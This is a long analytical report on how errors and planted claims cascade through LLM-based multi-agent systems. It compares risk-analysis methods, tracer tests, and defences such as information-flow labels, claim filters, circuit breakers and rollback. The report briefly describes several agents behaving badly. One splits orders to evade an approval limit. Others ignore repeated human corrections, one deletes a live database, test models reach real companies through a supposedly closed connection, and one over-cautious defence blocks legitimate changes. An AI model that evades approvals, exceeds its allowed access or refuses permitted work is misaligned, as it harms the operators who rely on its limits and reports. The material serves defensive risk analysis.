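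Two invented cases in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* also fit this method. In one, an agent managing a power grid during an outage reports that a substation is "stable", meaning no longer at risk of collapse. An agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout. In the other, one agent tries to keep products in stock while another tries to limit the money tied up in them. When the second agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Each agent meets its own target, but the company loses its bulk discounts.

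STPA produces a set of constraints that the design must satisfy. For example, the purchasing agent must not replace a part until it has read the supplier's own statement. The method doesn't estimate how often a constraint will be broken, and the list of control actions becomes long when agents have many tools.

### Models of interdependent infrastructure

Researchers who study power, water and telecommunications use network models to estimate how trouble in one service affects the others. One family of models is based on the economist Wassily Leontief's work on how industries depend on one another. In these models, each service's total loss equals its own direct loss plus a fraction of the loss in every service it depends on.

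The same arithmetic can describe the manufacturer if "loss" means the share of output that is wrong. Let *k* be that share for knowledge-base entries, *a* for the help agent's answers and *o* for purchase orders. Suppose an assistant also writes some new entries from old orders, which closes the loop. With invented values:

*k* = 0.02 + 0.3*o*

*a* = 0.01 + 0.9*k*

*o* = 0.01 + 0.8*a*

The first number in each line is the component's own error rate, and the second is how strongly that component depends on the one before it. Solving the three equations together gives 3.2% wrong entries, 3.9% wrong answers and 4.1% wrong orders.

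The analyst can now compare two repairs. If the company stops writing entries from old orders, the 0.3 becomes 0 and the share of wrong orders falls to 3.2%. With these values, halving the error rate for new entries from 2% to 1% has the same effect, but cutting the loop may be much cheaper.

In practice, nobody knows these values well, and they may change as the share of errors grows. Infrastructure models also usually measure lost service, so the method needs adapting for cases like the help agent, which never stopped answering.

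### Auditing the whole supply chain

The manufacturer can map its own system but not its vendors' systems. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that auditors should examine how components interact along the whole chain of suppliers. The paper uses "cascade" more broadly than this report does, for all the cumulative effects of components on one another, including effects that weaken or cancel an error.

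According to Neumann and Singh, most audits examine either a model in isolation or a finished application from the outside. Testing the model alone misses what the surrounding components do to its output, while testing the application may reveal a failure without showing which combination of components caused it.

They illustrate this with a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late work, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A model then writes a response to the crisis, and the employee's passing remark ends up in a formal report. An auditor who tested only the model might find that it had responded well to the crisis described in its input.

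Neumann and Singh propose examining the chain both by what each component changes and by who controls that component. In the valve example, the supplier has the original notice, the manufacturer has the summary and the customer has its own order. If the customer orders the wrong part, none of the three can see the whole path of the error. The proposal helps identify such gaps, but it is a research agenda without a tested audit procedure.

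Reid and colleagues provide something closer to a working checklist, which links conditions in a system to the failures they make more likely and to possible controls. For cascading failures, the main conditions are that agents pass free-form text to one another, they share a base model, and none of them checks the final result against the original task. The manufacturer's system meets at least the first and last of these conditions. The framework focuses on interactions between agents, so the employee's check in April is largely outside its scope.

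The methods overlap, but each finds something different in the valve example:

| Method | What the analyst needs | What it finds in the valve example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat lists (OWASP, Microsoft) | A description of the system | A false record could spread, and people could trust it too much | Which handover matters and how often it fails |
| Fault tree and probabilistic risk assessment | One loss, and probabilities for the events behind it | Four events that must coincide for an unneeded order | Loops, and shared causes unless the analyst adds them |
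| STPA | Losses, controllers and their feedback | Unsafe orders even when every agent follows its instructions | How likely those orders are |
| Infrastructure model | Dependencies and their strengths | How much the loop adds to the share of wrong orders | Why an agent accepts a particular claim |
| Supply-chain audit (Neumann and Singh) | Components and who controls them | No organisation can see the whole path | How to carry out the audit in practice |
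| Reid and colleagues' framework | The conditions of the deployment and who governs each agent | Free-text handovers and no check against the original task | How large each risk is |

For a small company, a map, a threat list and an STPA of the few actions that could cause serious financial loss are probably the best start, because they don't require probabilities. Fault trees and infrastructure models become more useful once the company has measured how its agents behave.

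### Tracer tests

A tracer test provides some of those measurements. The tester plants a harmless false claim in the system, then records how far it travels, how long it lasts and who corrects it.

The manufacturer could plant a notice that a supplier will discontinue an invented gasket. The claim is easy to recognise, and nobody can buy a gasket that doesn't exist. But nothing in the company's records would contradict it, so the test would show how readily the claim spreads and very little about how well the system corrects it. To measure correction, the tester also needs a false claim about a real part, with the correct price list available to the agents. That test belongs in an isolated copy of the system that can't send orders or emails. The tester has to verify the isolation first, since the Claude models in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests reached real companies through a connection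 the testers believed was closed.

To measure whether an agent has adopted a planted claim, the tester should run the same task with and without the claim and see whether the agent's decisions change. Counting repetitions of the planted sentence would not measure this. The tester has to run each version many times because agents often respond differently to the same input.

The map of the valve system suggests these tests:

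- Send the mail assistant notices with the qualification in the subject line, in the middle of a paragraph or in a footnote, and count how often the summary keeps it.
- Put a false summary in the knowledge base and a correct price list in the company's files, and see which one the help agent and the purchasing agent use.
- Leave the resulting order in the company's documents for a month, then ask the help agent whether the valve is still on sale.
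- Delete the summary and check whether the claim returns.
- Give the order to an employee and time how long it takes to trace the mistake back to the summary.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a similar test for an imaginary factory but reports no results from it. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units", and other agents then order materials, rearrange production and book trucks for ten times the real demand. The tester plants this one error in an isolated simulation and adds up the cost of everything that follows. The tester then gives the resulting plans to a supply-chain manager and measures the "time to discovery", which is how long the manager takes to find the original figure.

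Reid and colleagues recommend introducing faults wherever data passes from one part of the system to another, including corrupted outputs, contradictory tool results and services that stop responding. They also suggest slipping known errors into the queue of actions that people approve. These errors can come from past cases if experts first judge the cases without time pressure. The tester can then compare the experts' judgments with what employees catch under their normal workload.

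An accidental version of a tracer test happened in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues report that in mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and agents that found the file took it as evidence that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Each agent had spent more than eight hours searching before a person intervened to end the search. A test that only checked whether the agents could receive a correction would have missed the problem, because they received the correction several times and kept searching.

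### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what a company needs to know. Adoption is the share of planted claims that a component uses as premises after reading them. Reach is the number of agents, records and organisations that a claim affects. Time to detection is how long a planted claim remains in the system before a person or system recognises it as false. Recoverability is the share of affected records and actions that the company can find and reverse.

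Suppose the manufacturer plants 100 false claims and the help agent reads 80 of them. It uses 60 of those as premises, so its adoption rate is 75%. Those 60 claims end up in 180 records and orders. When the test ends, the manufacturer can find and correct 126 of these, or 70%. In a live system, the other 54 could cause new errors.

Time to detection can be misleading because some claims may never be found. If employees find 40 of the 60 claims, half of those within two days, reporting "two days" as the typical time leaves out the 20 that nobody found. The company should instead report that a third of the claims were still undetected when the test ended. It should also record whether an agent, an automatic check or a person found each claim. If people find nearly all of them, the final error rate could understate the danger of removing a human approval step.

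Many companies measure only the accuracy of the final answer, which can hide a growing problem. Suppose the help agent answers 1,000 questions a week. About 900 of them, it is asked about subjects that rarely change, and it gets 98% right. The other 100 concern recent supplier notices, and its accuracy on them falls from 90% to 60% as bad summaries build up. Overall accuracy falls only from 97.2% to 94.2%, although wrong answers about notices rise from 10 to 40 a week.

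Employees can also hide the decline by correcting more answers. If they correct 20 a week in January and 80 in June, the answers that reach customers may be equally accurate in both months. But by June the system depends much more on those employees, and customers will get more wrong answers if the employees are busy or start to trust the system more. Counting corrections would reveal the change.

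Even if none of 100 planted claims spreads, the true rate of spread could be as high as 3%, since a 3% rate would produce that result about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 tests with no spread. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. Since any multiple of zero is zero, a company that finds no spread in 100 tests should multiply the 3% instead. With a safety factor of three, it would plan for a rate of up to 9%.

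### How well the methods predict failures

All of this assumes that the analyst knows which components are connected, but agents can form connections while they work. Neumann and Singh describe an agent that searches for a suitable outside service each time it receives a task. A claim may then take a different route from one day to the next, so no map drawn in advance will contain every route. A company can limit the connections an agent may form, but this also makes the agent less useful. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't describe in advance.

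Testing a whole system also takes many runs, because the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents and the tester has to repeat each one. Agents can adapt to one another over a long period, so a short test may end before a problem appears. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends moving in stages from simple simulations to an isolated copy, a small pilot and a monitored launch. But it points out that people often supervise a pilot more closely than the final system. The pilot may look safe because employees are correcting errors they will later have no time to catch.

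Suppliers' agents are also hard to test, because the manufacturer usually can't inspect how they work or read their logs, and it can't plant false claims in another company's system without permission. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies whose agents deal with one another agree to run joint tests in a shared, isolated environment. That would help regular partners, but a company can't make such an agreement with the operator of every unknown agent that might read its website.

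There is also very little evidence that any of these methods predicts real incidents involving AI agents. Fault trees and STPA have long records in other industries, but with systems whose parts behave more consistently than language models. Microsoft says its year of red-team work confirmed some predictions in its first taxonomy, falsified others and revealed failures it had not anticipated. That work shows what skilled attackers could do, but not how often failures occur in ordinary use.

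Comparing these methods properly would require records of real failures, which are scarce. Reid and colleagues note that public incident databases mostly contain dramatic cases, such as a coding agent that deleted a company's live database. Companies rarely publish the smaller failures they find internally. If a wrong summary led a company to order valves it didn't need, the mistake would probably never appear in a public incident database, so nobody could use it to learn which method would have caught it.

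## What stops a cascade, and what can be undone afterwards?

A company can stop a cascade when a component accepts a bad claim, when the claim spreads, when an application stores it, or when an agent acts on it. The earlier it does so, the less it has to repair. If the help agent had refused to rely on the valve summary, the company would have had to correct only one entry. Once the company has paid for 2,000 steel valves, correcting the knowledge base won't recover the money.

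### Integrity labels

An integrity label records how trustworthy a piece of data is. In 1977, Kenneth Biba of the US research organisation MITRE set out the basic rule that low-integrity data must not influence high-integrity data. In the strict version, a program may not read anything less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. Under this rule, a purchasing agent could never read an outside email. Biba also described a looser version, in which a program may read anything, but its integrity level then falls to that of the least trustworthy data it has read.

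*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses a similar rule. FIDES labels everything an agent handles as trusted or untrusted. Anything made from several pieces of data is untrusted if any piece is. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. The code doesn't interpret the text, so an authoritative tone has no effect on the check.

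Suppose the manufacturer's policy lets the purchasing agent replace a part only on trusted data. The company trusts its employees' requests, its parts catalogue and the price list on the supplier's own site. It doesn't trust incoming email, because anyone can send it. The labels then develop as follows:

| Data | Made from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's notice | An outside email | Untrusted |
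| Summary in the knowledge base | The notice (untrusted) and the mail assistant's instructions (trusted) | Untrusted |
| Help agent's answer | The question (trusted) and the summary (untrusted) | Untrusted |
| Proposed order for steel valves | The answer (untrusted) and the parts catalogue (trusted) | Untrusted |

The code blocks the order without detecting the missing handle colour, and it would also have blocked the order if the supplier really had been discontinuing the valve. The block helps because somebody now has to consult a better source. Costa and colleagues also describe a more detailed label that lists everyone who could have written a piece of data. With that label, the employee who checks the records in April could see that the summary and the purchase order might share a source.

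Fetching the price list doesn't immediately help the purchasing agent, because the agent has already read the untrusted answer and everything it proposes afterwards is untrusted too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, where every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

FIDES limits this problem by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's input. It stores the text under a name, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the plan depends on the contents, a separate model with no tools reads them and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. A policy can accept such an answer because it is too short to carry an instruction.

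### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. Attackers' instructions succeeded 152 times against a basic GPT-4o agent, and never against FIDES with its policy checks on. But FIDES completed fewer tasks when nobody was attacking. It completed 52.5% of banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the basic agent, and 59.0% of office tasks, compared with 75.0%. Many of the banking failures were by design, because the tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

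Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, one model turns the user's request into a short program before reading any outside data. Another model, which has no tools, extracts values such as an email address from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks each tool call against the policy before making it. An attacker can change a value but can't add a step to the program.

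A plan written in advance doesn't suit a request such as "take care of what the caterer's email asks for", because the email determines the steps. *Trident* (2026) compares several defences on 45 new tasks, nearly all of which depend on outside content in this way. These are the results with GPT-4.1:

| System | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks if the user approves every request | Cost per run |
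|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% | $0.013 |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% | $0.063 |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% | $0.032 |
| FIDES with user approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | $0.038 |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | $0.102 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but finished fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. In 574 of its 1,215 runs, the policy denied a call that contained nothing from the attacker because the call depended on untrusted data. The two systems that asked the user for approval did much better, and no attack on them succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action.

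The researchers deliberately left out the newest models, which developers have trained to resist such attacks. The 68.1% therefore probably overstates the danger to an unprotected agent today. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without any defence, though 12.9% of the attacks on the new tasks succeeded. With that model, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of tasks under attack, and Trident completed 64.4%.

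### How much can one untrusted answer change?

Trident lets the planning model learn from untrusted text only through restricted answers, and it counts the information in each one. A yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit, and a choice among three suppliers carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Two yes-or-no answers and one such choice carry about 3.58 bits in total, which corresponds to 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible combinations. The researchers proved that if the answers and error signals together carry at most *b* bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2ᵇ courses of action, with everything else held fixed.

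In practice this limit is loose. The median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers, depending on the model, and another 5 to 10 for signals such as a failed call. Even 24 bits allow almost 17 million courses of action. *Trident* acknowledges that a single bit can select a harmful action and that the system doesn't judge whether content is true. A false yes to "Is the supplier discontinuing the brass valve?" could lead to the order for steel valves if the policy permits such orders.

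Labels therefore protect better against planted instructions than against honest mistakes. They also depend on which sources the administrator chooses to trust. If the manufacturer declared its knowledge base trusted because it is internal, the mail assistant's summary would become trusted as soon as the assistant saved it there, and the order would go through.

### Checking claims against outside evidence

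To find a false claim, a system has to compare it with a source that doesn't depend on it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) shows how a program can require an agent to use such a source. In its example, an agent compiles a bibliography. The function that adds a reference accepts only a special type of record, and only a lookup in DBLP, a database of computer science papers, can create a record of that type. The agent writes its own code, but before the code runs, an automatic check rejects it if it tries to add anything else.

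This would keep out the invented references that reviewers often miss. The agent could still add a real but irrelevant paper, and any mistake in DBLP would pass through. The manufacturer could similarly require that a replacement order include a status fetched from the supplier's price list. That would have stopped the steel valve order, but an outdated price list could lead the company to ignore a genuine notice.

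Outside evidence is useless if it was derived from the claim it is meant to check, as the purchase order was in April. Xing and Lin suggest a less demanding checkpoint, which sends an output to a person when the model is too uncertain about it. This misses errors the model is confident about, which can include dropping a handle colour. Li and colleagues propose limiting or rejecting a change to a stored claim when the evidence is weak but the wording strongly encourages acceptance. This rule targets claims that only look approved, the kind that spread most easily among agents, but it could also reject a true and urgent warning.

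### Filtering messages between agents

*From Spark to Fire* tests a filter that checks each message before other agents see it. The filter splits the message into individual claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It confirms claims that follow from these, rejects claims that contradict them, and treats the rest as uncertain. If it rejects a claim, it sends the message back to the agent that wrote it, with the conflicting evidence and a request for a new version.

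The filter's fastest mode passes uncertain claims on with a warning. The balanced mode looks up those from influential agents, such as agents that summarise or make decisions, and the strict mode looks up every uncertain claim. Xie and colleagues ran each defence about 1,080 times, across three agent frameworks, three kinds of task and three ways of wording a false claim. The computing each defence used is measured in tokens, the fragments of words that AI companies bill for.

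| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Result also usable | Tokens per safe run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Filter, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Filter, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Filter, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The 32% for self-review is an average of very different results. Self-review kept the false claim out of about 85% of final results when the claim was stated plainly, but only about 6% when it looked like company policy or an urgent security fix. The filter's strict mode kept the claim out of at least 92% of final results on average for every wording.

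Detecting the false claim barely helped when the filter couldn't block messages. In a separate test without blocking, 3.1% of runs ended free of the claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence, and the filter still used about 35,000 tokens. If a monitor flags a message but the next agent still receives it, that agent may adopt the claim before anyone reads the warning.

The balanced mode looks like the best tradeoff between preventing infections and limiting token use. In 100 runs, it prevents about four more infections than the fastest mode, using roughly 240,000 extra tokens for each infection prevented. The strict mode prevents about one more than the balanced mode, but uses an extra 2.7 million tokens. That could be justified before a large order, but not for sorting newsletters.

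The filter did worse in some settings. In LangGraph, its fastest mode blocked only 58.3% of false claims that looked like company policy, and no mode blocked more than 76.7% of those that looked like security fixes. The filter also used a reference collection that the researchers built for it, while a company's own collection may contain the error.

A wrongly confirmed claim could also make the filter reject true ones, because it rejects whatever contradicts a confirmed claim. If it had wrongly confirmed that the brass valve was discontinued, it could reject a later message that the red-handled version is still on sale. In a small test, the small language model that does the first comparison wrongly confirmed 2.3% of unsupported claims. That rate is low, but it matters more as the list of confirmed claims grows. The filter would need a way to reopen a confirmed claim when new outside evidence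 arrives.

### Circuit breakers

A software circuit breaker stops a process after a set number of failures or when a quantity passes a limit. Xie and colleagues use one to prevent endless rewriting. After a fixed number of attempts, their filter drops any claim that still contradicts the confirmed ones and attaches a high-risk warning to any claim that is still uncertain before forwarding it. This lets the agents continue, but an unverified claim may get through.

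The manufacturer could also put a breaker on purchasing. Suppose the agent normally replaces two parts a week, and the breaker stops it after five in one day. If a faulty update made the mail assistant mark 40 parts as discontinued, the breaker would block 35 of the orders. It would not block the single order for steel valves, because one replacement is normal. A second breaker could stop any order above a certain value, but a low limit would also stop ordinary orders. Breakers are better at limiting the size of a cascade than at catching the error that starts it.

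### Labels that last

A label protects stored data only if it outlasts the task that created it. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. If the mail assistant saved the valve summary under FIDES alone, the help agent would find it a week later without a label. MemLineage attaches the label to the memory entry, along with a record of what the entry was derived from. *Flowsh* (2026), which controls the commands an agent runs on a computer, stores labels with the files, so the labels carry over into later sessions.

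The labels also need to apply to individual memory items. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each item separately, because a single label for a whole session would make most of the memory unusable once the agent had read something untrusted. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that labels can still get lost when a model paraphrases or combines texts. Treating everything the model derives from untrusted text as untrusted would be safer, but could prevent the agent from doing much of its useful work.

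A company will eventually want to rely on information from outside. In *PerMIT* (2026), stored text becomes trusted only after the user has seen its exact words and confirmed them. The system then saves a confirmed copy and leaves the original marked as untrusted. This gives a clear record of who approved what. But an employee who saw the valve summary would probably confirm it, since nothing in it shows that a colour is missing. Displaying the supplier's notice beside the summary would give the employee a real chance of noticing the missing colour.

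### Limits on action

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its job requires. The help agent answers questions, so it doesn't need permission to place orders. The purchasing agent does, but the company could require approval for orders above €1,000. Trident's policies can also compare a new call with earlier calls, which would catch an agent that splits a large purchase into small ones.

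Permissions don't stop an agent from misusing an action it is allowed to take. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an agent with permission to send email can still leak confidential data in a plausible message. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore recommends adding information-flow labels to least privilege. With these labels, a company can allow email in general but block a message that contains data from the wrong source.

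Separate credentials limit the damage when somebody steals one or an agent misuses it. The account that publishes test software should not be able to publish the real product, and the help agent's password should not open the payment system. Separation fails if a credential gives more access than its owner believes, or if it still works after the owner tries to cancel it, as one did at Cline. After cancelling a credential, the owner should test that it no longer works.

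Some checks can run before an agent does anything. Nikolaou and colleagues translate an agent's whole plan into a map of its possible steps, then search the map for any path that breaks a rule, such as disconnecting a computer without approval. If they find one, the planning model receives that path and can repair the plan, and there is nothing to undo because no tool has run. The method simplifies loops, so it can reject a safe plan. Rules that depend on specific values still have to be checked while the plan runs.

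Human approval becomes less reliable as requests increase, so it is best reserved for actions that nobody can reverse, such as payments, publications and deletions without a backup. In the new tasks for *Trident*, the system asked for approval about once per attacked run, and only 5.7% to 8.8% of the requests showed the attacker's action. Each request displays the exact action and marks its untrusted parts, and each approval allows that action only once. An employee who sees the marks might ask why an order for 2,000 valves depends on an unverified email, but would have to find the answer elsewhere.

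Delaying an irreversible action leaves time to cancel it. If the manufacturer held large orders for two days before sending them, it could cancel any order it found to be wrong in that time. Nobody would have to spot the error immediately, but a delay doesn't help with urgent purchases or errors that take months to surface.

### Finding everything the error touched

Recovery starts with finding the first bad record, which is the one that is wrong although its inputs were right. An investigator works backwards from the steel valve order to the help agent's answer, then to the summary, then to the supplier's notice, and compares each record with the inputs that produced it. Here the notice was right and the summary was wrong, so the summary is the first bad record. If the investigator stopped at the answer, the summary would stay in place and could cause more mistakes.

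The investigator then works forwards to find everything derived from the summary. To make this possible, each output needs a provenance record that lists its exact inputs and their versions, the component that produced it, and when it was produced. The records that Li and colleagues propose for stored claims would also include the intermediate states. With a log of only final answers, the investigator could see that the help agent had been wrong, but not why.

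Listing cited sources isn't enough either, since an answer can depend on a text without quoting or citing it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' work, stresses that unsafe behaviour can arise from influence as well as content. Suppose the help agent had the summary in its input for 30 answers, relied on it for 12, and cited it in only five. The company should quarantine all 30, keeping them for the investigation but preventing agents from using them. It can then rerun each question several times without the summary to see which answers change.

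Xie and colleagues say their filter can also rebuild the history of a claim from old message logs, including logs from systems that never used the filter. They test only the live version, so we don't know how reliably this reconstruction finds the origin of an error. The filter also can't recover a step that nobody logged, such as one employee telling another that the valve is discontinued.

### Restoring and verifying

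Before deleting anything, the company has to pause the agents that write to the knowledge base. Otherwise an assistant could read the purchase order and recreate the summary during the repair. The company can then restore an earlier version of the whole knowledge base or repair only the affected entries. If the knowledge base gains 100 entries a day and the error is 30 days old, a full rollback discards 3,000 entries, even if only a dozen came from the bad summary. Selective repair keeps the rest but requires complete records of the sources each entry was based on.

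*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* recommends giving agent memory the protections common in databases, including version history, expiry dates and rollback. It also describes tamper-evident formats, which reveal whether anyone has altered an entry but not whether the original entry was harmful. The valve summary would pass such a check because nobody has changed it since the mail assistant wrote it.

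The company must also correct the cause, because if it only deletes the summary, the mail assistant may produce the same one when run on the notice again. To check the repair, someone should ask the help agent about the valve in several ways, search for other wordings of the claim, and confirm that the agent can still answer questions about parts that really are discontinued. Repeating these tests after a few weeks would show whether the claim has returned from a copy that the investigation missed.

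### Where rollback fails

Rollback works on data that the company controls. Many effects of a cascade lie outside its systems, and some have no earlier state to return to:

| What the error reached | What the company can do | What it must have recorded beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-base entry | Restore the previous version | Version history |
| Entries derived from it | Quarantine them and rebuild them from sound sources | The inputs to each entry |
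| Order not yet shipped | Cancel it | Which claim the order relied on |
| Payment | Ask for a refund | The recipient, the amount and the reason for paying |
| Published guide | Correct it and notify readers | Who received which version |
| Trained model | Retrain from an earlier version without the bad data | The data behind each version, and saved copies of the model |

If the purchasing agent pays for the steel valves, restoring the payment database to the previous day would only make the company's records wrong, because the money would still be in the other maker's account. The company has to offset the payment with a new action, such as returning the valves, and may have to pay for shipping. Offsetting actions can also conflict with each other. Xie and colleagues cite SagaLLM, a study that illustrates how agents without rollback and a shared check of the overall state can end up with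 conflicting bookings after a cancelled flight.

Published text is harder to take back, because customers' agents may already have saved the claim from the maintenance guide in their own memories. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes that removal becomes harder once memories have passed to other agents. With a list of customers who downloaded the guide, the manufacturer could warn them but couldn't make them search their records.

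Developers can't simply delete a bad document from a trained model, because training spreads its influence across a very large number of internal values that other documents also shape. Li and colleagues report that editing single facts in a model often has unintended effects on related facts. Retraining without the bad data is more reliable but can be very expensive. It also doesn't correct text that the old model has already written, or other models that developers trained on that text. Developers who didn't record which data went into which model can't tell which models to retrain.

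### When safeguards cause the failure

Every safeguard is another component that can fail. Suppose each purchase must pass five checks, and each check is available 99.9% of the time. If the checks fail independently, all five are available at once 99.5% of the time, so purchasing stops for about 44 hours a year, compared with about nine hours for a single check. The company could let orders through whenever a check is down, but an overload could then disable the checks just when errors are spreading fastest.

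Safeguards can also block useful work even when they function as intended. *From Spark to Fire* compares its filter with AGrail, which checks whole messages instead of single claims. AGrail kept the false claim out of 79% of final results, but only 11% of runs produced a result that was both usable and free of the claim. The paper's own filter took 150 to 218 seconds per safe run, compared with 92 for self-review. A defence that learns from past attacks can also become too cautious. In one case, an agent began refusing legitimate membership changes.

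Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, objects more broadly to letting agents repair systems. Hochstein expects agents to fix many problems, but predicts that they will eventually meet one they can't handle and make it worse. People would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done to it, possibly while the agents were still making changes. Hochstein draws on past failures of complex automation, such as the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, but gives no data on how often automated repairs go wrong. The forecast therefore can't establish that people working alone would do better overall.

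The objection applies much more to some safeguards than to others. Version history and provenance logs add storage and some work, but a fault in them doesn't have to stop an order. Spending limits and separate credentials can block legitimate work, but an employee can usually see which rule caused the problem and change it. Filters that rely on a model's judgment are harder to diagnose, and agents that repair other agents are probably the hardest. Xing and Lin suggest matching the amount of checking to the risk, which would keep the slowest and most complicated safeguards out of routine tasks.

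An agent that carries out repairs should itself have a circuit breaker that stops it after a few failed attempts. People also need an off switch that the agent has no permission to change. Regular drills would show whether the switch works and how much other work stops when someone uses it.

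## Could cascades of this kind become catastrophic?

None of the incidents described so far caused as much harm as a financial crisis or a long national blackout, and societies have recovered from both of those. An existential catastrophe would be worse, because humanity would go extinct or decline and never recover.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt event, typically brought about by a superintelligent system that pursues a harmful goal. Under the accumulative hypothesis, "a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions" weakens society until a further event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Cascades fit the accumulative hypothesis better, since each one may be minor.

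### Why a few cascades might be very large

Complexity theory is the study of systems whose many parts affect one another, such as insect colonies and financial markets. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that AI has several features that make such systems prone to rare, extreme failures, including feedback loops and dense connections. For example, a power cut can bring down the internet, which then causes more power cuts. AI could create a similar loop if it controlled the water supply that cools the data centres it runs on.

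If extreme failures are rare, we can learn little about them from a record of small ones. Suppose every cascade costs at least €10,000, one in ten costs at least €100,000, one in a hundred costs at least €1 million, and so on. Then one in 10,000 costs at least €100 million. An insurer that studied 1,000 cascades would have a 90% chance of seeing none that large. Its records would look much the same if spending limits made such losses impossible.

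Kolt and colleagues reason from other complex systems and don't show that AI cascades follow this pattern. They add that AI systems with few outside connections probably pose less severe risks.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that when AI agents take over roles from people, a network can become larger because software is easy to copy, faster because agents act quickly, and denser because one agent can deal with many kinds of partner. They cite a study by Gu and others in which a single altered image could spread harmful instructions through as many as a million agents. The number of steps grew with the logarithm of the number of agents. For example, if the number of affected agents doubled at each step, reaching a million would take 20 steps and reaching two million would take 21. The image was an attack, however, so the result doesn't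 show how far an accidental error would spread.

### Fast automated reactions

The argument that fast reactions could turn a local failure into a catastrophe has four premises:

1. Many automated systems react to the same signal or to one another.
2. Their reactions strengthen the signal, so they react again.
3. The loop does serious damage before anyone or anything interrupts it.
4. The damage reaches services that people depend on, and nobody can reverse it quickly.

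Speed matters mainly to the third premise. Suppose each round of reactions is 10% larger than the last. Sixty rounds later, the reactions are about 300 times as large. That takes a minute at one round per second and two months at one round per day. A supervisor who needs ten minutes to notice and respond can prevent that growth in the slow loop but not in the fast one.

The best-known precedent is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues report that trading volume reached almost eight times its level at the same time the day before, as high-speed trading programs entered a feedback loop. Later studies concluded that the programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it. A temporary halt in trading interrupted the loop, and prices regained most of their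 losses that afternoon.

In the crash, selling spread from one program to another without any false statement like the valve summary. The programs read the prices correctly, but for a few minutes those prices did not reflect well what the shares were worth. Everyone could see the fall, and anyone who thought the shares were cheap could profit by buying them. Few people would see a wrong entry in a knowledge base, and correcting it rarely earns anyone money. Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone at once, but nobody can halt the agents in thousands of separate companies that way. The crash is therefore good evidence that automated loops can act faster than people can respond, and that a simple halt can work. It is much weaker evidence about errors that remain in stored records for months.

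Some false claims can also become true when people act on them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the classic example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money, causing it to fail. If AI agents spread such a claim and moved their users' deposits, anyone who checked the next day would find the bank really was in trouble.

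Infrastructure operators have traditionally relied on separate networks and on decisions made at human speed. Thapa and colleagues argue that AI undermines both. They describe a safer arrangement, "bounded deployment", which limits what an AI system may do, what it can connect to and how far a failure's effects can reach.

This route depends most on the assumption that nothing interrupts the loop in time. If halts and limits work as they did in 2010, even a severe loop may do little lasting damage.

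### What financial authorities concluded in 2026

Financial authorities regard AI as a growing risk to stability, but as of early 2026 they had not found that it threatened the whole financial system. In April, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability told a UK parliamentary committee that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly" (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

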